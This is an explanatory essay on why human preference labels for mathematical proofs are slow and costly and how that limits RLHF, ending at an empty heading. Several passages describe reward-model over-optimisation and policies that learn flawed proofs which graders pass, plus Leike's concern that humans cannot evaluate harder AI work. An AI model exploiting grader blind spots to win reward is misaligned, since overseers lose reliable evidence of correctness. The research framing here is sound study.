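# Why human preference labels are expensive for mathematical proofs and other hard-to-check work, and how this limits RLHF

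## How RLHF turns human comparisons into a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good output but people can recognise one. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A second model learns from thousands of these choices to predict which answers people prefer. Developers then train the first model to write answers that the second one scores highly.

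RLHF needs many human comparisons, so each one has to be cheap, and most of them have to be right. We can reasonably expect this for chat replies, but much less so for mathematical proofs, partly because of how the training works and partly because of what a person has to do to judge a proof.

### The training loop

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and an algorithm makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Usually a program supplies the reward, such as the score in a video game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train on tasks that have no such program, like getting a simulated robot to do backflips. A person could not score every attempt, because these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Instead, people judged less than 1% of the behaviour, and a model trained to imitate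 their judgements scored the rest. The robot learned to do a backflip from 900 human judgements in under an hour.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same loop to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. After a first round of training on answers that people had written, the loop ran like this:

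1. The model in training, called the policy, writes several outputs for the same prompt.
2. A labeller, meaning a person who judges outputs, says which is better. One such judgement between two outputs is a comparison. OpenAI's team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine replies at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 comparisons.
3. The developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. It takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the score.
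4. The policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards higher scores. No human reads anything at this stage.

RLHF worked well enough that labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

The fourth step carries a risk. A reward model is only an imitation of human judgement, and a policy that trains hard enough against it will find outputs that score well and are bad, a failure called over-optimisation. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the game Pong when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless identical volleys. Ouyang and colleagues guarded against it by subtracting a penalty, so that for a prompt x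 and an output y the policy maximised

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where r is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes y, π₀(y | x) is the same probability for the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets how much drifting away from that model costs.

The other safeguard is to collect fresh labels as the policy changes, which costs money every time. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes developers buying comparisons in weekly batches, ideally on outputs from the model family they are training. A newer technique, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) lists it as a standard choice for models whose weights anyone can download. The technique saves a good deal of engineering,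 but someone still has to supply the comparisons.

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score them, mainly because they found that people could compare clips much more consistently. The clips lasted one or two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to answer the average query. Five thousand labels took roughly five hours of work, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. On the game Qbert, however, the policy never got past the first level with human labels, and the researchers suspected that short clips of the game were confusing and hard to judge.

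### From comparisons to scores

A comparison contains no number, so the developers need a rule that links comparisons to scores. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If outputs A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly gives the chance that one beats the other.

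To fit the reward model, the developers adjust it so that the choices the labellers actually made come out as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = −log P(chosen output preferred to rejected output)

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a labeller picks A is about 73%. If the labeller picks A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the labeller picks B, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap. The second adjustment is nearly three times as strong, because its strength is proportional to the probability the model gave to the answer the labeller rejected (0.73 for A, against 0.27 for B). This helps when the labeller is right and the reward model is wrong, but it also means that a mistaken label affects the model more than a correct one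 would have. Mistakes also raise the number of comparisons a project needs, by an amount that statisticians can calculate.

The formula fits proofs awkwardly. As Lambert points out, only differences in score matter, so adding 100 to every score leaves every prediction the same. The comparisons therefore don't establish a score above which a proof is correct, and the reward model can learn to rank one proof above another when both are wrong.

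The Bradley–Terry model assumes that labellers often err when two answers are close in quality and almost never err when the gap is large. Even for video clips, Christiano and colleagues doubted this enough to build in a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random. The assumption can fail badly for proofs, because a correct proof and a copy with one fatal error differ greatly in quality but look almost identical on the page. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, note that Bradley–Terry is common and successful in practice, but that it remains unclear why a tool for ranking players in games should suit reward modelling.

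### Two chat replies and two proofs

One of the sample prompts that Ouyang and colleagues published asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. Replies are short, and one weak idea doesn't invalidate the other four. A labeller has probably had a dull job at some point and knows what a useful suggestion looks like, so they can choose between two replies within a minute or so.

Now swap in two proofs of the same theorem, two pages each. To choose between them properly, the labeller has to

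1. know the subject well enough to follow both arguments, which at research level rules out nearly everyone, including most mathematicians from other specialities;
2. read every step of both, since an error can sit anywhere;
3. check each lemma a proof cites: that it exists, that it has the form the proof gives it, and that its conditions hold in this case;
4. decide, for every gap, whether the proof merely omits a routine detail or whether the argument fails there.

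These tasks can overlap, as in a proof about a function f that is continuous on the open interval (0, 1). Line six reads "f is bounded, by the extreme value theorem." The theorem is well known, so a hurried reader accepts the step. But the theorem requires a closed interval, which includes its endpoints, and the function 1/x is continuous on (0, 1) yet grows without limit near 0. If f in the original problem is also continuous at the endpoints, one added sentence repairs the step. If f could be 1/x, line six is false, and everything in the next page and a half that uses the bound is worthless, however careful and well written it is. The labeller cannot tell from line six which case applies, so they have to go back to the problem and work it out.

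A proof is valid only if every step is valid, whereas the quality of a chat reply is roughly an average over its parts. If each step of a 40-step proof is 99% likely to be right, independently of the others, the whole proof is right only about 67% of the time. If exactly one step is false, a labeller who checks ten of the 40 at random will miss it three times out of four. A flawed output that the labeller accepts as correct is called a false pass. Rushed labellers mostly make this kind of error, because they can reject a proof after finding one fatal flaw but must check every step before they can justifiably accept it.

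Grading one proof takes anywhere from minutes to hours, according to graders' records. Christiano and colleagues collected 5,000 labels with five hours of unskilled work. If comparing two proofs took an hour, the same number of labels would take 5,000 hours of expert work, or about two and a half years for one person working full time. Ranking many proofs at once helps somewhat, since a ranking of nine contains 36 comparisons. But the expert still has to read all nine in full, and Ouyang and colleagues found the comparisons within one ranking so closely correlated that their reward model overfitted when they treated them as separate data points.

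Experts are also scarce. Lambert reports that developers must book labelling for mathematical reasoning weeks ahead, and that a smaller contract for preference data of any kind costs around $500,000.

Even a well-informed comparison may not give the developer what they want. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. This is fine for chat replies, but a labeller who must choose between two broken proofs will pick the one that is closer to working or the one that reads better, and the reward model gets no information about which reason decided the choice.

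### Reporting a taste and giving evidence

Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that developers use preferences when there is no right answer, such as which poem is better or which tone is kinder. Whether a proof is correct does have a right answer, so a labeller who approves one is making a factual claim rather than expressing a taste, even though the interface may be the same for both tasks.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three things that labellers might be doing. They might extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They might provide independent evidence about some fact, including facts about what a community believes. Or they might exercise authority, as representatives of the public who are entitled to settle a question. Labellers who judge whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral are mainly extending the designers'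 judgement, since there is no fact to discover and the tone is largely the company's to choose. When they judge whether its advice on a medicine's dose is correct, they are providing evidence.

Coyne does not discuss proofs, but they clearly belong in the same category as the dose. The category matters because the three roles call for different labellers and different checks. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened labellers partly by how often the labellers agreed with them. Designers in that position can overrule a labeller. But a designer who cannot follow a proof has no basis for correcting a labeller who can, and cannot write an answer key to test labellers against.

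Any two of InstructGPT's labellers gave the same judgement on about 73% of items. Much of their disagreement may be harmless differences of taste, but when two mathematicians disagree about whether a proof is valid, at least one of them is wrong. A developer can hire three experts, at three times the cost of one, and take the majority view. Coyne thinks majority voting is defensible for objective facts, but its reliability depends on the voters making errors independently, and three experts reading the same plausible misuse of the extreme value theorem may well all miss it.

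Coyne's main advice is to split labelling into separate dimensions and recruit labellers suited to each. For proofs, that would mean asking whether the argument is correct separately from which version reads better. This seems right, because a labeller can judge style in a minute but needs an hour to check correctness. If a single click has to cover both, style will probably decide a rushed comparison.

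### Leike's worry

These costs would be only a budgeting problem if tasks stayed equally difficult, but Jan Leike, who worked on both the 2017 and the 2022 papers, expects them to get harder. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) said that models take on harder tasks as AI progresses, while the difficulty of the tasks that humans can reliably evaluate "doesn't scale with AI progress". Leike expects RLHF to start failing around the point where tasks become too hard for humans to evaluate reliably. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) described the same problem as answering yes-or-no questions without access to the true answers. Leike said developers can mostly pay people to answer for now, but eventually won't be able to.

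For proofs, the crossing point depends on who is judging. A typical crowdworker is already past it on a two-page proof in analysis, while a specialist can still judge the proof, but slowly. Paying for specialists moves the crossing point somewhat further out, but it does not make the human line slope upwards.

Leike's hope rests on the principle that evaluating something is usually easier than producing it. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can choose between phones they could never build. Leike conceded exceptions such as handwriting, where signing your own name is easier than telling whether a signature is yours. The principle mostly holds for proofs, since following an argument generally takes less effort than finding it. But it compares checking and writing for the same person, and in RLHF a model does the writing. If the model can produce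 a proof in minutes, an hour of human checking is expensive no matter how long a human would have needed to write the proof.

Leike proposed to "use AI to help humans evaluate what the hell AI is doing". This is a form of scalable oversight, the general name for methods of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. Leike's example was a large program with subtle bugs, many of which a person reading it alone will miss. If a second model points to a line and names an input that makes it fail, the person can confirm the bug fairly easily. A mathematician could similarly check an error in a proof if an assistant pointed to line six and wrote down 1/x. The assistant may still overlook the worst flaw, and once its own work becomes too hard to check, people need some other way to know when to trust it. Leike called finding one a core open part of the plan.

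When Leike returned to the subject in January 2026, in *Alignment is not solved*, he was far more optimistic about aligning AI in general. He attributed much of the success of current methods to people still being able to read and understand what models wrote. But his team at Anthropic had not made much progress on what the essay calls "hard fuzzy tasks", even though its scalable oversight research had targeted them for much of 2025. The team did not really know why, but its best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which it had labels don't benefit from reasoning. Proofs are not fuzzy, because a proof either establishes its theorem or doesn't, though finding out takes time and skill. Judging a research proposal also takes time and skill, and two experts who have put in both may still disagree.

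## What statistics says about slow and error-prone labels

Developers who buy human judgements pay

total cost = labels needed × minutes per label × wage per minute

Difficult work raises all three factors, and because they multiply, the total rises much faster than any one of them. The table compares two imaginary projects, using round numbers for times and wages.

| | Comparing two chat replies | Comparing two proofs |
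|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | 5,000 | 13,300 |
| Minutes per label | 2 | 60 |
| Hourly wage | $20 | $100 |
| Total cost | $3,300 | $1.33 million |

Proofs take longer to label than chat responses and need scarcer, more expensive labellers. People also make more mistakes on them, so more labels are needed. Under the table's assumptions, two labellers agree on 90% of the chat comparisons but only 65% of the proof comparisons. The extra time, higher pay and additional labels together make the proof project 400 times as expensive as the chat project.

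### Random mistakes

Suppose two labellers answer the same yes-or-no question, such as whether output A is better than output B, and each of them errs with probability p, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

a = (1 − p)² + p²

and a little algebra gives

2a − 1 = 1 − 4p + 4p² = (1 − 2p)²

Suppose a vote for A counts as +1, a vote for B counts as −1, and each vote is wrong with probability p. If A is better, the average vote is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, so mistakes shrink the signal from 1 to 1 − 2p. The random scatter in an average of n votes shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a signal half as strong takes four times as many votes to detect. In general, the number of labels needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2p)², which equals 1/(2a − 1), where a is the probability that two independent labelers agree.

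| Agreement rate | Each labeller's error rate | Labels needed, relative to perfect labellers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 1.25 times |
| 72% | 17% | 2.3 times |
| 65% | 23% | 3.3 times |
| 55% | 34% | 10 times |

InstructGPT's labellers agreed about 73% of the time, which is close to the second row. The penalty for random mistakes is fairly mild until agreement nears 50%, the rate expected from random guessing. Such mistakes therefore add less to the cost of judging proofs than hours and wages do.

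The formula also shows when faster labelling saves money. Suppose a labeller errs 5% of the time after an hour comparing two proofs, and the developer cuts the time to 30 minutes. Each label now costs half as much, but the saving disappears if the error rate rises above about 18%.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves that the same factor applies to training language models on comparisons. Its method corrects the training loss for randomly flipped labels. If a fraction ε of the labels are flipped, the method needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons to give the same guarantee as it would with clean labels. The proof covers direct preference optimisation with a simplified class of models, and the paper shows that the same correction works in the loss for a reward model. To use the correction, the developer has to know the flip rate or guess it by trying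 several values.

Without a correction, randomly flipped labels make the model less confident. *ROPO* (2024) shows that if the true chance that people prefer A is P and a fraction η of labels are flipped, a model trained with direct preference optimisation learns P + (1 − 2P)η. With a true preference of 90% and one label in five flipped, it learns 74%. A still ranks higher, but its lead in Bradley–Terry score roughly halves.

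### How many comparisons a reward model needs

The factor above compares noisy labels with clean ones. The number of clean labels depends on how complicated the reward is. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, treated the reward as a weighted sum of d known features of an answer. After n comparisons, the error in the estimated weights is, with high probability, at most about

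(C / γ) × √(d / n)

where C is a constant and γ depends on how widely rewards can vary. To halve the error, the developer must buy four times as many labels, which would take the proof project in the first table from $1.33 million to $5.3 million. No cleverer method escapes this in the worst case, since Zhu and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the policy's shortfall that falls at the same √(d/n) rate.

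γ shrinks exponentially as the range of rewards widens. When one answer is far better than another, nearly every labeller picks it, so the choice carries almost no information about how much better it is. This is a problem for proofs, where a correct argument should have a much higher reward than a broken one. Validity is also unlikely to be a weighted sum of any small set of features, so the theorem probably describes an easier problem than the real one.

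Another weakness of the bound on the weights is that it measures error only over the kinds of answer that appear in the comparisons. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four possible answers in which a policy trained on the standard estimate falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the developer buys. An answer that labellers hardly ever saw can get a far too high score by chance, and a policy that picks the highest-scoring answer will then choose it. The remedy is pessimism, which means lowering the score of anything the data covers poorly. InstructGPT's penalty for drifting away from the original model has a similar effect, and the theorem gives a reason for it. A reward model for proofs needs this protection at least as much, because a policy can easily produce a style of argument that no labeller has ever graded.

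Better methods can cut the number of labels. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons and asked for labels where the reward model was most uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 labels they matched ordinary RLHF that used 200,000, and they projected that a million labels would match a billion. However, their labeller was another AI model that chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so its mistakes were exactly the kind that the theory handles well. The prompts were also general ones rather than proofs. Waiting for people to read proofs would also slow the training. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes about 310 rounds, which would take more than a year at one working day per round.

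### Mistakes that more labels don't fix

The analysis so far assumes that labellers' errors are independent. If a misused theorem fools every labeller, they all agree and are all wrong, but their agreement lowers the error rate estimated by the formula. Suppose 10% of proofs fool everyone, and each labeller errs independently on 5% of the rest. Two labellers will agree on about 91% of proofs, which gives an estimated error rate of 4.5%. The real rate is 14.5%, and buying more labels won't correct the errors on the 10% of proofs that fool everyone.

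Partly shared errors limit the value of a panel. If the errors of k judges have correlation ρ with one another, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, report that nine leading AI models acting as judges carry about two effective votes. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, and at that correlation even a panel of a thousand would never be worth more than 2.3 judges. Mathematicians may well have more varied blind spots than AI models do, but people who learned a subject from the same textbooks will share some of them.

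The formula can also overstate labeller error. If 70% of people like short answers and 30% like long ones, two labellers will agree only 58% of the time even if neither makes a mistake. The developer wants to know about this disagreement, and the Bradley–Terry model can represent it as a 70% chance of preferring the short answer. The agreement rate alone cannot separate differences in taste from errors, which matters more for research proposals than for proofs.

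### Passing flawed proofs

Labellers who judge proofs mostly err by missing flaws, and how much this matters depends heavily on the share of proofs that are sound. Suppose ten of 100 proofs are sound, and a labeller passes all ten but misses the flaw in 10% of the other 90. The labeller then passes 19 proofs, of which nine, or 47%, are flawed. Two such labellers would agree on 84% of the proofs if their misses were independent, so a fairly high agreement rate doesn't show that the proofs they pass are sound.

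With the same labellers, 9% of the proofs they passed would be flawed if half of all the proofs were sound, but 91% would be flawed if only one in a hundred were sound. A pass is therefore least trustworthy on problems the model can barely solve, which are the ones developers most want it to learn from.

A second reader helps here with little extra work, because only the 19 proofs that passed need another reading, which makes 119 readings in all. If the second reader also misses 10% of flaws, independently of the first, about one of the nine flawed proofs will pass again, along with the ten sound ones. If both readers miss the same flaws, all nine will pass.

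A training set in which half the approved proofs are wrong sounds hopeless, but there is a good argument that it isn't. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed training on pass-or-fail verdicts. In their simplest case, the share q of a model's answers to a problem that are wrong changes over time as

dq/dt = −η (J/σ) q² (1 − q)²

where η is the learning rate, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and J is the rate at which correct answers pass minus the rate at which wrong ones do. When J is positive, q falls towards zero, so errors in the verdicts slow the training down without changing where it ends. In the example above J is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the model should learn almost as fast as it would from perfect labels. A correct proof passes every time and a flawed one only one time in ten, and training acts on that difference. Experiments on programming tasks, in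 which Rad and colleagues corrupted the verdicts at random, showed the predicted switch from learning to unlearning as J crossed zero.

The argument holds only if every flawed proof has the same one-in-ten chance of passing. Suppose instead that 90% of flawed proofs contain algebra slips, which labellers always catch, and the other 10% misuse a theorem, which labellers never catch. The average false-pass rate is still 10%, and nine of the first 19 passes are still flawed. But proofs that misuse a theorem now always pass, as correct proofs do, so training makes both more common. Once the model stops making algebra slips, all its remaining flawed proofs misuse a theorem, and the false-pass rate has risen from 10% to 100% even though the labellers are no worse than before. Every proof then passes, so the labels can no longer train the model to favour correct proofs over flawed ones.

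This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone, because training uses only the verdict. Flawed proofs that pass may even have an advantage over correct ones, since a correct proof of a hard theorem can require an idea the model lacks, while almost any problem allows a plausible misuse of some theorem.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced this pattern with arithmetic problems and a checker that wrongly accepted answers close to the right one. By about the 50th training step, nearly every wrong answer passed, and the model stopped improving below the level it reached with an accurate checker. Other systematic errors made accuracy collapse, even when few wrong answers passed at first. But *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that false passes did not multiply when models trained on ordinary software tests that were too lenient,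 although close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. A developer who knows only a labeller's average error rate cannot tell which of these outcomes to expect.

### Ranking nine wrong proofs

Another problem with comparisons is that when few proofs are correct, few pairs contain both a correct and an incorrect proof. If a labeller ranks k proofs and c of them are correct, only c(k − c) of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs do. In a ranking of nine proofs, 20 of the 36 pairs differ in correctness if four proofs are correct. If only one is correct, eight pairs differ, and all eight carry the same information, that this one proof is right. If none are correct, there are no such pairs.

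When each proof has a 10% chance of being correct, a set of nine contains no correct proof 39% of the time, and the average set yields 6.5 useful pairs. At a 1% chance, 91% of sets contain no correct proof and the average yield is 0.7 pairs. At this rate, if reading a proof takes an hour, each useful pair requires almost 13 hours of expert time.

Such rankings can still be useful, since models can learn from well-labelled comparisons even when every answer is wrong, as Lambert notes. For proofs, the labeller must then judge which failed attempt came closer, which can be harder than finding the flaw in each. For example, a proof with five sloppy steps may take only an afternoon to fix, while one with a single false step near the end may be beyond repair.

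Judging each answer separately as pass or fail doesn't avoid the shortage either. In the equation from Rad and colleagues, a model trained with perfect labels learns fastest when it is right half the time. At a 10% success rate it learns about a fifth as fast, at 1% less than a hundredth as fast, and at 0% not at all.

Companies that sell training tasks already take this into account. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, found that buyers want tasks the model solves at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A program can grade 128 attempts very cheaply. An expert who spent an hour on each would need more than three working weeks to grade them all, and only one might be correct.

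### Spending $2,000 on one label

Expensive labels would be manageable if RLHF needed only a few of them for hard tasks. Suppose a model has already learned most of what people want from many cheap comparisons on short tasks, and a thousand hard examples are enough to extend this to long ones. A developer with $2 million could spend $2,000 on each example, which buys ten hours from an expert at $200 an hour. If each label instead took a full working week, 100 experts could finish the set in 50 working days.

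This price is not unusual, since Barber and Denain report that laboratories commonly pay $200 to $2,000 for one training task, and occasionally $20,000. But those tasks come with an automatic grader, so a laboratory can reuse them for any number of attempts, whereas an expert's verdict covers only the proofs the expert read.

Some evidence suggests that a large model may need only about a thousand accurate labels. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) trained models to classify answers on a fixed budget, at hypothetical prices of $1 for an accurate label and $0.10 for an unreliable one. Buying only unreliable labels worked best for budgets up to $64, a mixture worked best between about $256 and $512, and buying only accurate labels worked best from $1,024 upwards. Larger models needed fewer accurate labels. On a set of exam questions,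 256 to 1,024 accurate labels drew out most of what a model with 70 billion parameters knew, but did not reliably do so for one with 8 billion.

The tasks were easy, with known answers, and the models mostly knew those answers beforehand, so the labels only had to show them which of their abilities to use. The case for few but expensive labels depends on the same being true for proofs, so that a model that can write a long argument can also recognise a broken one once a thousand examples have shown it what to look for. Statistics can't settle whether training on easier tasks carries over to judging harder ones, so that has to be tested by experiment.

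The argument also assumes that one round of labels is enough, but developers usually need new labels as the policy changes. Lambert mentions that Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Fourteen rounds at $2 million each would cost $28 million, which the largest laboratories could afford, but they would also take 140,000 hours of expert time, or about 70 years of full-time work for one person.

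Finally, the $2,000 has to buy a correct verdict. By the false-pass calculation, if 10% of the proofs are sound and the developer wants no more than one flawed proof among every 20 that pass, the experts have to catch 99.4% of the flawed ones. Ten hours may be enough to check a two-page proof, but they allow only six minutes a page for a 100-page proof.

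## Records of grading mathematical proofs by hand

Several research teams have had people grade AI-written proofs, usually to test models or to train AI graders. Among the teams that published grading times, the fastest took about six minutes per proof and the slowest about two and a half hours. Most of the proofs were for problems from mathematical olympiads, the school contests that lead up to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The labellers judged proofs one at a time rather than in pairs, but comparing two proofs properly requires checking both.

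### Thirteen judges and 5,062 proofs

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains human verdicts on 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 contest problems. Thirteen judges graded the proofs in four weeks. All had competed at the IMO or reached the final stages of their country's selection for it. The team thought judges could not reasonably spend hours on each problem, so it organised the project for speed. A judge saw the problem, the official solution if there was one, and the proof, then marked the proof correct or incorrect and briefly explained why.

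Four experienced judges first graded about 300 proofs as a trial, around 35% of them twice, and the team used what it learned to improve the instructions. The final rules were fairly lenient. A proof passed if it would earn at least five of the seven points available in a contest, so one with a small calculation error or a missing case that anyone could fill in could still pass. A proof failed if it called a non-obvious step trivial, left out heavy algebra, generalised from a pattern without proof, or cited a theorem that the judge could not quickly find online.

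Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs, or roughly 500, and agreed on 90.4% of them. If their mistakes were independent, the formula from the previous section gives each judge an error rate of 5%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 3.5% to 6.5%. Random mistakes at this low rate add little to a project's cost.

But the judges' errors were mostly flawed proofs that they passed. Dekoninck and colleagues traced most of the disagreements to an error that one judge had overlooked, and clearer instructions could not prevent such oversights. If all the disagreements arose this way, one judge passed a flawed proof that the other rejected in 9.6% of the double-graded proofs, and any given judge made the mistake in half of these cases, or 4.8% of proofs. The judges passed 43% of all proofs, so about one in nine passes would be false, before counting any flaws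 that both judges missed. This figure matters more than the 5% to a developer who trains a model on the approved proofs.

Judges can easily overlook an error because incorrect proofs rarely include any warning. Among more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, the team found only 114 that included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and all but five of those came from OpenAI's o3. Some errors also occur in a single short step. One proof by DeepSeek's model R1 correctly shows that X ≥ 3 − S/3, for a quantity X and a sum S, and that S ≥ 3. It then substitutes 3 for S and concludes that X ≥ 2. But S has a minus sign in front of it, so a larger S makes the bound weaker. If S were 6, the first inequality would guarantee only that X ≥ 1. The proof therefore does not establish that X ≥ 2, but a judge reading at normal speed sees a routine substitution.

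Citations can also mislead judges. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same geometry problem from the 2004 IMO shortlist in more than 15 solutions, always at points where it seemed stuck. Often the problem it was solving had nothing to do with geometry. A judge who doesn't look up the cited problem could easily accept the citation.

The team did not publish the judges' pay or hours, but the schedule gives a rough upper limit on their time. Thirteen people working full time for four weeks would work about 2,080 hours, or 25 minutes per proof, including second readings. The real figure is probably well below that, because the judges did varying amounts of work and, for most of the project, had AI-written notes on possible flaws to speed them up.

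### Checking every step

For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) paid for much slower grading. They collected 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems from three of the leading models of 2025, and had annotators judge each of the 1,860 steps separately. These judgements are called step labels. The data company Turing supplied 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field.

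Their instructions were far stricter than those of the Open Proof Corpus. A step passed only if

- its calculations were right;
- it followed from earlier steps that were themselves correct;
- any theorem it used had all its conditions met, and the step stated the theorem's conclusion correctly.

If a solution claimed that a second case followed "by a similar argument", the annotator had to confirm that the argument applied to that case. The annotator also failed any step that relied on an earlier mistake, even if the step's own reasoning was fine. In the instructions' example, a solution claims that 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8, and both steps count as wrong. When a proof left out a case, there was no faulty text to mark, so the annotator failed the last step.

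Grading one solution took 90 minutes on average. Three rounds of review together took another 63 minutes, and the longest solution took up to four hours. The project used over 500 hours in total, which is two and a half hours per solution and 16 minutes per step. These times are for annotators who could use the internet, mathematical software and language models.

The step labels contain information that a single verdict would lose. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the three models, got more than half of its steps right but produced only four fully correct solutions out of 72. With pass-or-fail grading, the other 68 would all get the same label, whether they went wrong at the second step or the ninth. But some of the step labels added little, because once an annotator has found an error, every later step that depends on it fails automatically, however long it takes to read.

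Reviewers settled disagreements before publication, so the finished labels don't show how often the first annotator was wrong. But paying for three further readings suggests that the first was not reliable.

### From six minutes to two and a half hours

*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on building an AI grader, records the fastest grading. Four undergraduates labelled 864 proofs in about 90 hours, or about six minutes per proof. Two of them judged each proof and a third settled disagreements, so each label took about three minutes. Hard2Verify's annotators spent 24 times as long on each proof.

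The gap remains large even without the extra rounds of review. Hard2Verify's first annotator alone took 90 minutes, about 30 times as long as an undergraduate took to label one proof. Step labels explain part of the difference, since a typical solution had nine steps and each needed a verdict. But the annotator still averaged nearly ten minutes per step, and the undergraduates judged a whole proof in a third of that time.

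Much of the rest probably comes from the standard of rigour, because checking every condition of every theorem takes far longer than deciding whether a proof basically works. Expertise may add to this, since someone with a graduate degree knows more ways a step can go wrong, but experts should also follow routine steps faster. Experts raise the cost mainly through their higher wages.

Repetition may matter just as much. The 864 proofs were 48 attempts at each of 18 problems. After working through a problem once, a labeller can go straight to the difficult step in the next 47 proofs. Hard2Verify had at most three solutions per problem, so its annotators had to start afresh far more often. None of the projects varied these conditions one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributes. But labelling many attempts at a few problems is probably much cheaper than labelling the same number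 of proofs on different problems.

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), a project on university mathematics, falls between the two extremes. It recruited 48 people with doctoral-level training, who spent over 1,000 hours on more than 1,300 proofs, or about 46 minutes per proof. They judged only problems from the fields they published in, and they scored each proof, justified the score in writing and marked the errors. Two experts read each proof where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The mathematics was more advanced than in Hard2Verify, but each proof took less than a third of the time, which suggests that grading time depends more on the level of detail required than on how advanced the mathematics is.

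| Project | Labellers | Proofs | Minutes per proof | Hours for 100,000 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 4 undergraduates | 864 | 6 | 10,000 |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | 13 olympiad contestants | 5,062 | at most 25 (estimate) | at most 41,000 |
| Gonzalez and colleagues | 48 with doctoral-level training | over 1,300 | 46 | 77,000 |
| Pandit and colleagues | 52, mostly with graduate degrees | 200 | 150 | 250,000 |

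Teams also differ in how many proofs they give to a second reader. Dekoninck and colleagues did so for a tenth of their proofs. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), two experts scored the same half of a set of 464 contest proofs and discussed their disagreements. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two experts independently scored all 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, then met to agree on a single score wherever they differed.

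The Open Proof Corpus could instead have used second readers only on the proofs that passed. This would have added about 2,200 readings, or 43% more work, and caught most of the false passes, except those with errors that every reader misses.

### 50,000 comparisons

A developer who wants 50,000 comparisons, each between two proofs that nobody has graded before, needs 100,000 proofs graded. At the undergraduates' speed, this takes about 10,000 hours, a year's work for five people, and costs $200,000 at $20 an hour. At the speed of Hard2Verify's annotators, it takes 250,000 hours, a year's work for 125 people, and costs $25 million at $100 an hour. A team of 40, the size of the one that labelled data for InstructGPT, would need more than three years. By then the policy would have changed many times, and nobody would still be using the model that wrote the proofs.

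If experts ranked the proofs nine at a time, they would need only 12,500 proofs, and the slow method would take about 31,000 hours. The real saving would be less than eightfold because comparisons within one ranking overlap.

If labeling mistakes are random, it is statistically better for a developer to pay for many quick labels than for fewer careful ones. Suppose the careful labels are wrong 5% of the time. A label that takes one twenty-fourth of the time is still the better buy unless its error rate exceeds about 41%, and undergraduates judging olympiad proofs are surely more accurate than that.

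The case for slow grading depends on the flaws that a quick reader misses every time. Comparing quick and careful labels for the same proofs would show how many such flaws there are, but no project has published both.

### What fifteen students earned

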